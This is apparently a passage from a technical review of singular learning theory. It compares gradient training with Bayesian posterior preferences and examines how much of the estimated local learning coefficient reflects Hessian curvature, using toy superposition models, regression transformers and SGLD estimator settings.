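Neubauer and Assis report in *toy models of superposition 2* that they reproduced the original results and then trained 4,000 networks of the same size on data with varying numbers of active features. Solutions with lower loss generally had higher estimated learning coefficients. When few features were active at once, the best solutions were hexagons, but runs that started near a random 4-gon seldom reached them. A few trials suggested that runs with a step size ten times larger would have reached them more often. Many of the poorer runs had permanently inactive outputs, which fits the explanation above for why training can get stuck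 at the 5-gon. When more features were active, the best solutions were pentagons or 4-gons instead.

Neubauer and Assis also describe a hexagon with arrows of length √2 and biases of −1 as the global minimum, and note that Chen and colleagues had not classified it because the loss is not analytic there. But Neubauer and Assis used features that are either 0 or 1, and their hexagon reproduces a single active feature perfectly. With Chen and colleagues' inputs, which vary between 0 and 1, its loss is 0.083, higher than the 5-gon's. The hexagon does not affect the switch that Chen and colleagues measured.

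Later work has studied other transitions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies how trained toy models go from representing some of their features to representing all of them. It treats this transition as continuous, and finds only a mild increase in fluctuations near it and no peak in the fluctuations of the loss. The transition is a change in the trained solution rather than a jump of posterior mass as n grows. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) is closer to the original experiment. It develops a Bayesian theory of how attention learns to copy, and compares the theory's predictions with networks sampled from the posterior by noisy gradient steps.

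*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) acknowledges that the link to ordinary training is still conjectural. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) propose in *Almost Bayesian* that stochastic gradient descent eventually settles into a modified posterior that accounts for how accessible each region is. If so, training could fail to reach a 6-gon that the unmodified posterior favors.

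## Whether gradient training follows the posterior's preferences

The posterior is a distribution over parameters that depends on the number of examples, n, while training moves a single parameter vector one step at a time. With a fixed dataset, n stays the same however long training lasts. With a stream of new data, the number of examples seen grows, but each example affects only one gradient step, whereas the posterior weights all examples equally. Predictions about how the posterior changes with n therefore apply to training only if some quantity in the run affects the parameters as n affects the posterior.

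### Gradient noise as a temperature

One candidate is the noise in stochastic gradient descent. Each step of size η uses a gradient estimated from a batch of B examples, so it contains a random error. Suppose this error is Gaussian, never changes and is equally strong in every direction, with variance σ² for a single example. With small steps, training then eventually visits each point w with a probability proportional to

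e^(−2B·L(w)/(ησ²))

The corresponding factor in the posterior is e^(−nL(w)), so 2B/(ησ²) takes the place of n. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes η/B as an effective temperature and links it to a bias towards wider minima.

With σ² = 1, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 16, the effective n is 3,200, regardless of the size of the dataset or the length of the run. Cutting the learning rate tenfold raises the effective n to 32,000, so under these assumptions, lowering the learning rate resembles adding data.

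*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) also assumes that batches are much smaller than the dataset and that the gradient noise varies slowly across parameter space. Its temperature formula has an extra factor of 1/n, which is hard to justify because the noise in a small batch hardly depends on the dataset size n.

Researchers can satisfy the noise conditions by adding Gaussian noise of the right size to every step, which is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Ordinary training does not satisfy them. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that the link to Bayesian inference requires uniform noise and a non-degenerate loss, and that neural networks have neither. Requiring a non-degenerate loss excludes the minima on which the curvature and degeneracy accounts disagree.

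### Noise that follows the curvature

If a network's predicted probabilities match the data, the covariance of its per-example gradients equals the Hessian. Alignment between gradient noise and the Hessian changes which solutions training favors, and *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) cites evidence that this alignment occurs in practice.

In a direction with curvature h, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηh and adds noise of variance η²h/B. For small ηh, the two effects balance when the displacement has a variance of about η/(2B), whatever h is. The table compares this with the posterior at a minimally singular minimum.

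| Quantity | Posterior | Training with Hessian-shaped noise |
|---|---|---|
| Variance along curvature h | 1/(nh) | η/(2B) |
| Average rise in loss from that direction | 1/(2n) | ηh/(4B) |
| Average rise in loss from all directions | λ/n | η × trace/(4B) |
| Exactly flat directions | Spreads along their whole length | No noise |

The rise in loss under the posterior depends on the number of curved directions, and therefore on λ, while the rise under training depends on the trace. For example, one minimum might have 20 directions of curvature 10 and another 100 directions of curvature 1. Their learning coefficients are 10 and 50, but their traces are 200 and 100. With the step and batch sizes above, gradient noise raises the loss by 0.031 at the first minimum and 0.016 at the second. Under the posterior at n = 3,200, the rises are 0.003 and 0.016, so the order is reversed.

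The quantity η × trace/(4B) is also the extra term that training minimises in the solvable model of linear networks, if the noise matches the Hessian. When label noise is uneven, the noise no longer matches the Hessian, so training can end at sharper solutions.

The last row of the table matters for degeneracy. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* points out that training can get stuck along a degenerate direction where a Bayesian learner would not, as may have happened at the 5-gon in the toy model of superposition.

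*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) derives a preference for flatness from a steady state proportional to e^(−L/α), where α is the temperature. The derivation approximates each minimum by a quadratic bowl, so it works only for minima with the same number of curved directions, as does Zhang and colleagues' entropy. If minima differ in that number, the same steady state also implies a preference for degeneracy, with 1/α in place of n.

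Training may have no steady state, or the gradient noise may not be Gaussian. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports that gradient noise in deep networks often has heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a Gaussian.

### Slow diffusion and the modified posterior

Hennick and De Baerdemacker try to extend the link with Bayesian inference to degenerate minima. Under Brownian motion, the distance travelled grows as the square root of time, but late in training the weights usually move more slowly than that. They compare this slower movement to diffusion through a porous material, with the learning coefficient λ as the dimension of the pores. Distance then grows as t^(s/(2λ)), where s, the spectral dimension, describes how fast the process reaches new volume.

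One of their predictions is that s never exceeds λ, and their measurements agree. But they calculate s by multiplying the fitted growth exponent by 2λ, so the prediction holds whenever the exponent is at most ½, whatever value of λ they use. This agreement confirms that the weights move no faster than Brownian motion, but not that λ controls their speed.

The exponents ranged from 0.49 for a language model with 33 million parameters to 0.001 for VGG16, an image classifier. With an exponent of 0.001, doubling the training time increases the distance travelled by only 0.07%. Any steady state such a network reaches must be local, so it is not evidence about which of several distant basins training will reach.

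One study compared training with the posterior directly, using many copies of a small network that learned to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. The researchers sampled the posterior by SGLD and grouped the solutions into clusters. Ordinary training produced solutions in one cluster more often than posterior sampling did, but the two distributions almost coincided after a correction for accessibility (KL divergence 0.009). The researchers chose the correction's length scale by checking how well the theory fitted the trained networks, so some of the agreement comes from the fitting. The theory also assumes large batches and does not fully cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

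### Learning rate, batch size and momentum

Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18 on small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, varying one training setting at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum (which carries part of each step into the next) all lowered the estimated learning coefficient and raised test accuracy. Training loss fell to about zero in most runs, so it could not explain these differences. A penalty on large weights also lowered the estimates. The true learning coefficient of ResNet18 is unknown, so only comparisons between runs are meaningful.

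The temperature picture predicts all three shifts. Momentum μ multiplies the effective learning rate by 1/(1 − μ), so the temperature is proportional to η/(B(1 − μ)). A higher temperature means a smaller effective n, which shifts the posterior's weight from solutions with low loss toward solutions with low λ.

Flatness mostly predicts the same shifts. Higher learning rates lower the largest stable curvature, 2/η, and small batches lower the curvature at which training settles. Momentum has opposing effects. It strengthens the noise, which should favour flatter minima, but it also raises the full-batch stability limit to 2(1 + μ)/η. With μ = 0.9 the limit is 3.8/η, so training can stay at minima almost twice as sharp as without momentum. Measuring the Hessian in the momentum runs could therefore have been informative, but the comparison tracked only estimated λ, accuracy and loss.

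If the temperature picture is right, only the ratio of learning rate to batch size matters, so doubling both should leave λ unchanged. Lau and colleagues did not vary the two together. The picture is also doubtful at the end of these runs, because gradient noise disappears once a network fits every example perfectly.

### Natural gradient descent

Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), in *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD*, compared natural gradient descent (NGD) with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). NGD multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly each direction in parameter space changes the network's output probabilities. NGD therefore takes relatively larger steps in directions that barely affect the output, and the researchers expected this to carry training away from highly degenerate regions.

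They trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. In the main comparison, both optimizers used a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 128. Natural gradient descent reached solutions with a higher estimated λ across a range of network sizes, and with a higher Hessian trace. Inverting the Fisher matrix exactly is unstable, so they first added a multiple κ of the identity to it. Reducing κ, which makes the method less like ordinary gradient descent, raised λ further.

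They also trained a network by stochastic gradient descent until its loss and λ had levelled off, then continued from the same point with each optimizer. λ then often rose under natural gradient descent, while under ordinary descent it stayed level or rose more slowly. As a control, they raised the ordinary learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.01 instead of switching optimizers. λ did not rise, so they concluded that large steps alone were not responsible.

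That control is weak, because in Lau and colleagues' experiments higher learning rates lowered λ anyway. Using equal learning rates also doesn't make the two optimizers comparable, because when κ is large, natural gradient descent becomes ordinary descent with a learning rate of η/κ, which may be far from η. The design also did not match the two optimizers' losses.

Curvature offers another explanation. Near a minimum where the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian, each step of natural gradient descent with learning rate η and damping κ multiplies the displacement along a direction of curvature h by 1 − ηh/(h + κ). With η = 0.01, this factor is always between 0.99 and 1, so the method is stable at minima of any sharpness. Ordinary gradient descent with the same η cannot stay at a minimum whose largest Hessian eigenvalue exceeds 200. If that limit affected these runs, natural gradient descent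 would reach sharper minima than ordinary descent even if it had no bias against degeneracy.

The final comparison does not distinguish between the two accounts because λ and the trace were both higher. Over time, though, λ levelled off while the trace kept falling. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment at matched losses.

### Transformers that learn ridge regression and lose it

Carroll and colleagues ran the most detailed test of the posterior account in transformers. Each training sequence contains 16 examples of one linear regression problem. Each input x has eight random coordinates, and its label is t·x plus noise of variance 0.125, where the vector t is the task. The network must predict each label from the earlier examples in the sequence. Every sequence uses one of M fixed tasks.

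There are two good ways to solve these regression tasks. Ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients, ignores the list of training tasks and works on new ones. The other method memorises the M training tasks, compares the examples with each one, and averages the tasks, giving more weight to those that fit better. It has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution for any finite M, but does badly on new tasks.

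Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters, varying the number of training tasks from 1 to 32,768 and adding one run with unlimited tasks. All runs started from the same weights and lasted 150,000 steps, with 1,024 new sequences per step. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to the memorising method, and those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression. The runs with 182 and 256 tasks ended in between.

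For M from 16 to 128, the networks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. Their loss on new tasks fell towards the ridge level and later rose. The table shows when this loss was lowest.

| Training tasks M | Behaviour at the end | Step with lowest loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Memorising | 2,570 |
| 32 | Memorising | 3,180 |
| 64 | Memorising | 9,200 |
| 128 | Memorising | 14,700 |
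| 256 | In between | 29,700 |
| 362 | Ridge | 28,300 |
| 1,024 | Ridge | 145,300 |

They explain this by a tradeoff between loss and λ. With few tasks, memorising has both lower loss and lower λ than ridge regression, so training goes straight to it. With more tasks, memorising has the higher λ, so ridge regression is preferred at first and memorising later, once loss matters more. With many tasks, memorising has only slightly lower loss but much higher λ, so the switch comes very late.

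The estimates partly fit. Networks trained on many tasks had similar estimated learning coefficients, which the researchers took as the value for ridge regression. The value for memorising rose with the number of tasks, M, and passed the ridge value at about the point where the temporary ridge phase appeared. But it stopped rising above M = 32, which surprised the researchers. They suggest these networks may have memorised the tasks only approximately. Some sampling runs for networks trained on few tasks had also not settled, and above the threshold there was no memorising network to measure.

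### Did ridge regression have to give way?

If memorising has the lower loss, the posterior must eventually prefer it for any finite number of tasks, yet in training no network with 362 or more tasks switched to memorising. Carroll and colleagues consider four possible reasons but reach no firm conclusion: too little capacity, too little training, networks losing the ability to change late in training, and a real difference between training and Bayesian inference.

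A network of this size should be able to store 362 tasks, which take only 2,896 numbers, but it might have trouble computing with them. Smaller networks did have slightly lower thresholds. The loss of adaptability also has some support, because estimated λ fell late in training in every run, at roughly the time the switch stopped happening. In an earlier study by Hoogland and colleagues, many weights collapsed towards zero during a similar fall.

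Too little training is a poor explanation if each sequence counts as one data point. Five examples are usually enough to identify which of the 362 tasks is in use, but they give ridge regression no information about three of the eight directions, so its squared error on the next prediction is about 3. Averaged over the sequence, memorising lowers the squared error by roughly 1.2. The gap in λ cannot exceed half the number of parameters, or 1.3 million. Even with that gap, n/log n = Δλ/ΔL predicts a switch at about 18 million sequences, or step 18,000, and training used 154 million sequences. Converting squared error to a log-likelihood with the data's actual noise level would make the predicted switch even earlier.

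The switches that did happen are also hard to match to the formula. From M = 32 to M = 128, the time the loss on new tasks took to reach its minimum grew 4.6-fold, while the loss gap shrank by only about a sixth. To fit the formula, the gap in λ would have to more than triple, but the estimates for memorising had levelled off over that range.

The effective n from gradient noise does not explain the order in which the solutions appeared. The learning rate rose steadily for the first 50,000 steps, so the temperature should have risen and the effective n fallen. A network in a steady state would then have moved towards the simpler solution, but these networks moved away from it. However, they were trained with Adam, to which the simple temperature formula does not strictly apply. It seems more likely that ridge regression came first because training could reach it sooner.

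Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, fitted a similar tradeoff with a different measure of complexity. They wrote the log odds of memorising over generalising after N training steps as

γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK^β

Here ΔL is the loss advantage of memorising, and ΔK^β is the difference between the two methods' complexities, each raised to the power β. Each method's complexity was estimated by compressing the code and data needed to run it. The exponent 1 − α makes evidence grow more slowly than the number of steps, a discount that Carroll and colleagues' formula lacks. With three fitted constants, the model predicted transformer outputs very accurately in regression, classification and a task of drawing balls from urns.

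In this model, the time until memorising becomes dominant grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, and it can become infinite if the two methods make nearly the same predictions. In the urn task, even networks trained on many tasks kept drifting slowly towards memorising. Ridge regression could therefore persist because the shift to memorising is extremely slow, rather than because training permanently favours ridge regression, though at 362 regression tasks the two methods' predictions are still far apart.

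Training may also produce a mixture of two solutions rather than one or the other. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that when transformers lost the ability to learn from context, they ended up with a hybrid of in-context learning and information stored in the weights.

Carroll and colleagues did not measure the Hessian, so their study cannot separate degeneracy from curvature. If memorising solutions become sharper as M grows, a curvature penalty would also produce ridge regression followed by memorising. They compare their estimator to measures of expected sharpness, since it measures how much the loss rises when the parameters move. The networks with 32 to 128 tasks would be the best ones in which to measure the Hessian's trace and rank. In those networks, the switch to memorising came later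 and later while estimated λ stayed level, so a curvature score that kept rising would explain the delay better than λ does.

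## How much of a measured learning coefficient is curvature

Nobody can calculate the exact learning coefficient of a large trained network, so experiments estimate it. The estimator measures how much the loss rises, on average, when the parameters move away from the trained solution. Curvature alone makes the loss rise, so an estimate might reflect little beyond the Hessian spectrum. On a quadratic loss the estimator has an exact formula, which shows how much curvature could contribute under the settings researchers have used.

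### The estimator

Lau and colleagues start from the trained parameters w* and sample nearby parameters w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²)

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. It always appears multiplied by n, so nβ acts as an effective number of examples. The localisation strength γ keeps the samples near w*. In a direction where the loss is constant, they spread out with a standard deviation of 1/√γ. The estimated learning coefficient is

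λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − L(w*))

The factor nβ comes from the volume law. If the volume with excess loss below ε is cε^λ, the excess loss of the samples has a density proportional to ε^(λ−1)e^(−nβε). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean by nβ gives λ. The argument omits the localisation term and requires nβ to be large enough to keep the samples where the volume law holds.

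The sampling uses SGLD, the noisy gradient method described earlier. Each step multiplies the gradient on a small batch by −nβ and adds −γ(w − w*), which pulls the sample towards the trained parameters w*. It then scales the sum by half the step size δ and adds normal noise of variance δ. For their regression transformers, Carroll and colleagues ran 8 chains of 4,000 steps, discarded the first 2,500 steps of each and averaged the loss over the rest.

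The recommended setting in Watanabe's theory is β = 1/log n, which makes nβ about 72,000 for a million examples. Hoogland and colleagues explain that such large values of nβ force the sampler to take very small steps, so they used much smaller values. In several published experiments, nβ is between 10 and 70. At these values, the samples can have a far higher loss than the trained network. For example, an estimate of 60 at nβ = 30 means that the samples' loss is on average 2 higher than the trained network's, which is far from the limit of small tolerances that defines λ.

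### Its value on a quadratic loss

Suppose the loss is exactly quadratic around w*. Along a direction with curvature h, a displacement x adds ½hx² to the loss, so the sampling probability is proportional to exp(−½(nβh + γ)x²). This is a bell curve with variance 1/(nβh + γ). The average rise in loss from that direction is ½h/(nβh + γ). Multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives

λ̂ = ½ Σ nβh/(nβh + γ) = ½ Σ h/(h + α), where α = γ/(nβ)

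The sum of h/(h + α) over the Hessian eigenvalues h is the effective dimension that David MacKay introduced for Bayesian neural networks, and the soft rank that Shoham and colleagues favour as a flatness score. It is a soft count of the eigenvalues above the threshold α. Each eigenvalue adds half its term to the estimate, so one 100 times the threshold adds 0.495, one equal to the threshold adds 0.25, and one 100 times smaller adds 0.005. Each contribution is below ½, so the total stays below half the Hessian rank. Muta and Imaizumi note the same bound for MacKay's dimension.

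The curvature part of an estimate is half of this soft count. If every nonzero eigenvalue is far above the threshold α, the curvature part is close to half the Hessian rank. If every eigenvalue is far below α, h/(h + α) is close to h/α, so the curvature part is close to the Hessian trace divided by 2α. The same estimator can therefore approximate either a count of directions or a scaled trace, depending on γ and nβ.

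Directions with no curvature can also contribute. If the loss rises as cx⁴ and the localisation is weak, the samples follow exp(−nβcx⁴), and the average of nβcx⁴ is exactly ¼ whatever the value of c. Likewise, a direction in which the loss rises as x⁶ contributes 1/6. These are the correct contributions to λ, but strong localisation reduces them by keeping the samples where the rise in loss is negligible. The fourth-power contribution is about 3nβc/γ² when nβc is much smaller than γ², and 0.18 when the two are equal.

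### Published settings

Carroll and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01, so their threshold was an eigenvalue of about 0.0003. At the other extreme, Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, report nβ = 10 and γ = 300 for the language model Pythia-6.9B, which gives a threshold of 30.

The threshold for the regression transformers of Hoogland and colleagues was probably between 0.2 and 1, but it is harder to establish because their paper uses conflicting conventions. Their tuning guide defines one coefficient for the gradient, δnβ/2, and one for the pull towards w*, δγ/2. With both set to 0.01 and a step size δ of 0.0003, nβ and γ are both about 67 and the threshold is 1. But their table of settings divides by n where the guide multiplies by it, which would make nβ implausibly large. Elsewhere they give nβ as m/log m for batches of m examples, which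 is 148 for their batches of 1,024 and lowers the threshold to 0.45. Their formula for the sampling step also has an extra factor of ½ on γ, which would halve the threshold again, to about 0.2, if the code contained it.

The threshold for their two-layer language model is less ambiguous. With nβ at about 22, it is 4.6 if γ was 100, the value given in the text, and 9.2 if γ was 200, the value given in the table.

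For example, every solution on the curve ab = 1 has λ = ½, but the curvature is 4 at (1, 1) and 200 at (10, 0.1). The last two columns give the part of the estimate that comes from curvature.

| Experiment | nβ | γ | Threshold | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 30 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hoogland and colleagues, regression | 67 | 67 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
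| Hoogland and colleagues, two-layer language model | 22 | 100 | 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Chen and Murfet | 10 | 300 | 30 | 0.06 | 0.43 |

With the Pythia settings, the flatter solution would appear seven times as degenerate as the sharper one, although their learning coefficients are equal. A threshold of 30 isn't necessarily high for Pythia, because its eigenvalues may be much larger than 4. Chen and Murfet found no measured Hessian spectra for large transformers, so their best comparison was a small image classifier whose largest eigenvalue was 150.

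However, one of their theorems requires low curvature. They split the patterns in text into modes, from strong to weak, and prove that removing the weak modes barely changes the estimate. With the Pythia settings, the proof assumes that no curvature in the sampled region exceeds 30. Each term h/(h + 30) then lies between h/60 and h/30, so at a minimum of the loss the curvature part is between 1/120 and 1/60 of the trace, which makes it proportional to the trace to within a factor of two.

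Researchers usually choose these settings to make the sampling stable, without reference to any particular eigenvalue. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes tuning them by looking at plots of the loss during sampling. In a good plot, the loss rises above its starting value and then fluctuates around a steady level. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, chose a value of γ at which small changes leave the estimate unchanged.

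That criterion works well if the spectrum has a gap and the threshold falls inside it, but Scherlis and Belrose argue that real spectra tail off without a gap. For eigenvalues of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the curvature part rises from 78 at a threshold of 10⁻⁴ to 785 at 10⁻⁶, with no plateau. The measured learning coefficient of such a network therefore has no single value and depends on the threshold.

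### The case that degeneracy relabels flatness

At a minimally singular minimum, λ is half the Hessian rank, and on a quadratic loss the estimator gives half a softened version of that rank. If trained networks end up at minima like these, degeneracy summarises the Hessian spectrum. It is a better summary than the trace for some purposes, but it adds nothing to a complete account of curvature.

Some measurements fit this view. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) estimated λ for two-layer linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a hidden layer of varying width r. The matrices of rank r form a smooth surface of dimension r(200 − r), so a network that uses its full width has r(200 − r) curved directions. Half that number is 3,750 at r = 50 and 5,000 at r = 100. The estimates closely followed a quadratic in r that peaks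 at r = 100, as this count predicts, so higher-order degeneracy is not needed to explain them.

The statistical benefits of a low effective dimension can be shown without singular learning theory. *Distribution-Dependent Analysis of Gibbs-ERM Principle* (2019) considers a learner that picks parameters at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially as the loss rises. It proves that near a minimum, a soft count of Hessian eigenvalues controls the learner's expected loss on new data. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) uses a similar count at the trained parameters to bound how much predictions change, on average, when one training label is replaced by a fresh one. The 2019 result requires the Hessian to change slowly around the minimum, and the 2026 result requires it to be invertible after adding a penalty on large parameters.

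*My impression of singular learning theory* raises a further doubt, based on numerical precision. Computers store parameters as rounded numbers, and engineers keep using fewer digits. If good generalisation depended on properties that only exact, continuous functions have, lower precision should harm it. The estimator has a similar problem with resolution. A fourth-power direction and a quadratic direction with curvature equal to the threshold both contribute ¼, so a single estimate cannot distinguish them.

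### Replies to the relabelling argument

Even if every minimum were minimally singular, the number of curved directions (the Hessian rank) could still rank minima differently from the scores that most of the literature on flatness uses. Of the two minima compared earlier, the one with 20 directions of curvature 10 has the lower learning coefficient (10 against 50), but the one with 100 directions of curvature 1 is flatter by trace and by largest eigenvalue. Defending flatness by using the Hessian rank therefore means giving up the trace and the largest eigenvalue as measures of it.

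This reply works for λ but not for every estimate of it. The curvature parts for these two minima are 10 and 50 at the lowest threshold in the table, and 9.1 and 25 at a threshold of 1. At a threshold of 30 they are 2.5 and 1.6, which reverses the order and matches the trace's. An experiment with a high threshold can hardly show that degeneracy differs from average curvature.

Higher-order directions are a stronger reply, because they contribute to λ but don't appear in the Hessian's spectrum. The width-2 linear network with all its weights at zero has a Hessian of zero and λ = 3/2. With weak localisation and a large nβ, the estimator should therefore return about 3/2, and none of that would come from curvature. It is still an open question whether such directions add much to the estimates for ordinary trained networks.

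Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) make two other arguments for the estimator in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. The first is that fine ripples in the training loss can distort second derivatives at a point, whereas the estimator largely smooths them out by averaging over a region. The second is that their Hessian trace uses second derivatives at one point and their estimated λ uses first derivatives at many points, so the two are unlikely to share errors and their agreement is not trivial. That is fair for numerical errors, but on a nearly quadratic loss the formula above makes some agreement inevitable.

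### A subtraction test

Measurement could settle the dispute. A researcher would compute a trained network's Hessian spectrum using the same loss and data as the sampler, calculate the curvature part at the chosen nβ and γ, and subtract it from the estimated learning coefficient. If the remainder is close to zero across a wide range of settings, then the estimate for that network is just a measure of curvature.

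A remainder at one setting could have many causes, so the test also uses how the remainder changes when γ and nβ are multiplied by the same factor. This scaling leaves the curvature part unchanged, because that part depends only on the ratio of γ to nβ, but it changes the contribution of a fourth-power direction, which depends on nβ/γ². The table shows a quadratic direction at the threshold and a fourth-power direction for which nβc = γ² at the original settings.

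| Both strengths multiplied by | Quadratic direction | Fourth-power direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

This part of the test does not require a measured spectrum. If the estimate stays the same as both strengths change, the sampled region is effectively quadratic. If the estimate changes, something beyond curvature at w* is contributing.

The remainder left after subtracting the curvature part need not come from degeneracy. Ordinary curved directions usually have a fourth-power term too, so the loss rises as ½hx² + cx⁴. When the samples spread widely, the fourth-power term dominates and the direction contributes about ¼ to the measured coefficient. The curvature part may already count that direction as nearly ½, which leaves a remainder of about −¼. If a network had equal numbers of such directions and truly degenerate ones, their remainders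 would cancel.

Raising nβ while holding γ fixed separates curved directions from degenerate ones. It narrows the samples until curvature dominates in every curved direction, and the negative remainders disappear. In a truly degenerate fourth-power direction, the remainder rises to ¼ and stays there.

The test also correctly handles bent valleys such as that of (x − y²)², which can look like a fourth-power direction. When γ is much smaller than nβ, the samples follow the bend and the remainder is close to zero. When γ equals nβ, the remainder can reach 0.08, so a threshold of 1 on γ/(nβ) is too high to rule out mistaking a bent valley for a fourth-power direction.

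### Errors that could imitate a remainder

The quadratic formula assumes infinitely small sampling steps. With a step size of δ, a direction with curvature h contributes more by a factor of 1/(1 − δ(nβh + γ)/4). At the regression settings of Hoogland and colleagues, taking nβ and γ both as 67, a direction with an eigenvalue of 100 would contribute about 1 instead of ½. Above an eigenvalue of about 199, the sampler would become unstable, much as gradient descent does when curvature exceeds 2/η. A researcher who ignored this factor could mistake steep directions for higher-order degeneracy.

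Training rarely stops exactly at a minimum, and the remaining gradient also biases the estimate. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates that if the loss is linear with a gradient of length g, the samples drift downhill and the estimate is −(nβg)²/γ. At the settings of Carroll and colleagues, a gradient of only 0.01 in flat directions would lower the estimate by 9, enough to cancel the contribution of 36 directions in which the loss grows as the fourth power.

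A behavioural loss would avoid the slope, because the trained network is always an exact minimum of it. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) uses one, the squared difference between the outputs of the altered network and those of the trained one. Scherlis and Belrose chose KL divergence partly for the same reason. With such a loss, the subtraction test would measure the degeneracy of the network's behaviour, which may differ from that of its training loss.

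Cai also develops an alternative estimator, first proposed by Imai in 2019, that could help with the test. It multiplies the variance of the sampled losses by (nβ)². A gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ) has variance λ/(nβ)², so under the volume law this estimator gives λ as well. It doesn't need the value of L(w*), which is useful when the trained network is not at a minimum. On a quadratic loss it equals ½ Σ (h/(h + α))², with each term squared. The two estimators therefore disagree about directions near the threshold:

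| Direction | Estimate from the average loss | Estimate from the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature far above the threshold | ½ | ½ |
| Curvature equal to the threshold | ¼ | ⅛ |
| Fourth power, weak localisation | ¼ | ¼ |

Computing both would distinguish a fourth-power direction from a quadratic one at the threshold, which the usual estimator alone cannot do. The variance is harder to measure, though, because losses on small batches vary even when the parameters stay the same. Cai evaluates each sampled network on several independent batches and subtracts the variation between them. In five small networks trained on MNIST, batch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40. The corrected estimate fell to a low point in mid-training and then rose, while the uncorrected one fell between epochs 40 and 100 in every run. The leftover slope also affects this estimator, but in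 the opposite direction, adding (nβg)²/γ.

Sampling error makes small remainders hard to detect. For their regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues report a standard deviation of 4.2 between repeated estimates, averaged over training. That is about the combined contribution of 17 fourth-power directions, so a single estimate could miss that many. Averaging many runs would reduce the random error but not any bias. In the toy model of superposition, Chen and colleagues estimated 9.0 for the 6-gon, where λ is exactly 8.5. The curvature part cannot exceed 8.5 there, so subtracting it from the estimate would leave a remainder of at least 0.5, even though the solution has no higher-order degeneracy.

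Networks with known learning coefficients would be well suited to calibrating the method. Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark of such networks, using deep linear networks with 100,000 to 100 million parameters. In the larger networks, two samplers that adapt their step sizes to each parameter ranked the learning coefficients reliably over a wider range of settings than the other samplers did. But good rankings appeared at smaller step sizes than accurate estimates did, and the subtraction test needs accurate estimates.

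### The closest existing measurements

No published study appears to have subtracted the curvature part from an estimated learning coefficient. Wang and colleagues came closest when they compared the estimate for a small language model with the Hessian trace, the trace of the Fisher matrix and an approximate Hessian rank, which is the number of eigenvalues above a cutoff. With a cutoff of γ/(nβ), this rank would be a sharp-edged version of the soft count, so half of it could have been compared directly with the estimate. But their rank estimates depended heavily on the cutoff and other settings, and they considered the results inconclusive.

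Other studies have varied one of the two strengths. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* sweeps the temperature and fits the estimate as a straight line in 1/log(nβ). Watanabe's formula predicts this line, because without localisation the estimate should be λ − (m − 1)/log(nβ), where m is the multiplicity. But changing the temperature also moves the threshold, so quadratic directions can enter or leave the count during the sweep, and finding out how many did would require measuring the spectrum.

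Chen and Murfet describe the inverse temperature β as a control on resolution, because raising it lets rarer patterns in the data, such as uncommon word pairs, affect the estimate. They note that studies of transformers have rarely varied β except to tune the sampler. Their account also makes a sweep harder to interpret, because an estimate that rises with nβ may reflect rare patterns with slight curvature and no higher-order degeneracy.

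Matveev and colleagues take the eigenvectors of the behavioural Hessian in order of curvature and count how many they need to reconstruct a network that performs nearly as well as the trained one. In one experiment, a "student" network learned to imitate a "teacher" network. Each extra neuron in the student, with its 21 parameters, added 10.8 directions to the count until the student was as wide as the teacher, and only 1.7 after that. Most of the parameters added beyond the teacher's width were therefore redundant, and second derivatives were enough to reveal it. On MNIST, however, the count kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The method cannot detect higher-order degeneracy, because the ordering and the directions both come from the Hessian.

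The regression transformer of Hoogland and colleagues would be a good candidate for the full test. It has about 50,000 parameters, so its Hessian has about 2.5 billion entries and takes up 10 gigabytes in single precision. A threshold near 1 would also make the calculation easier than one of 0.0003, since errors in the smallest eigenvalues would hardly affect the soft count.

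## Training runs in which the two measures move apart

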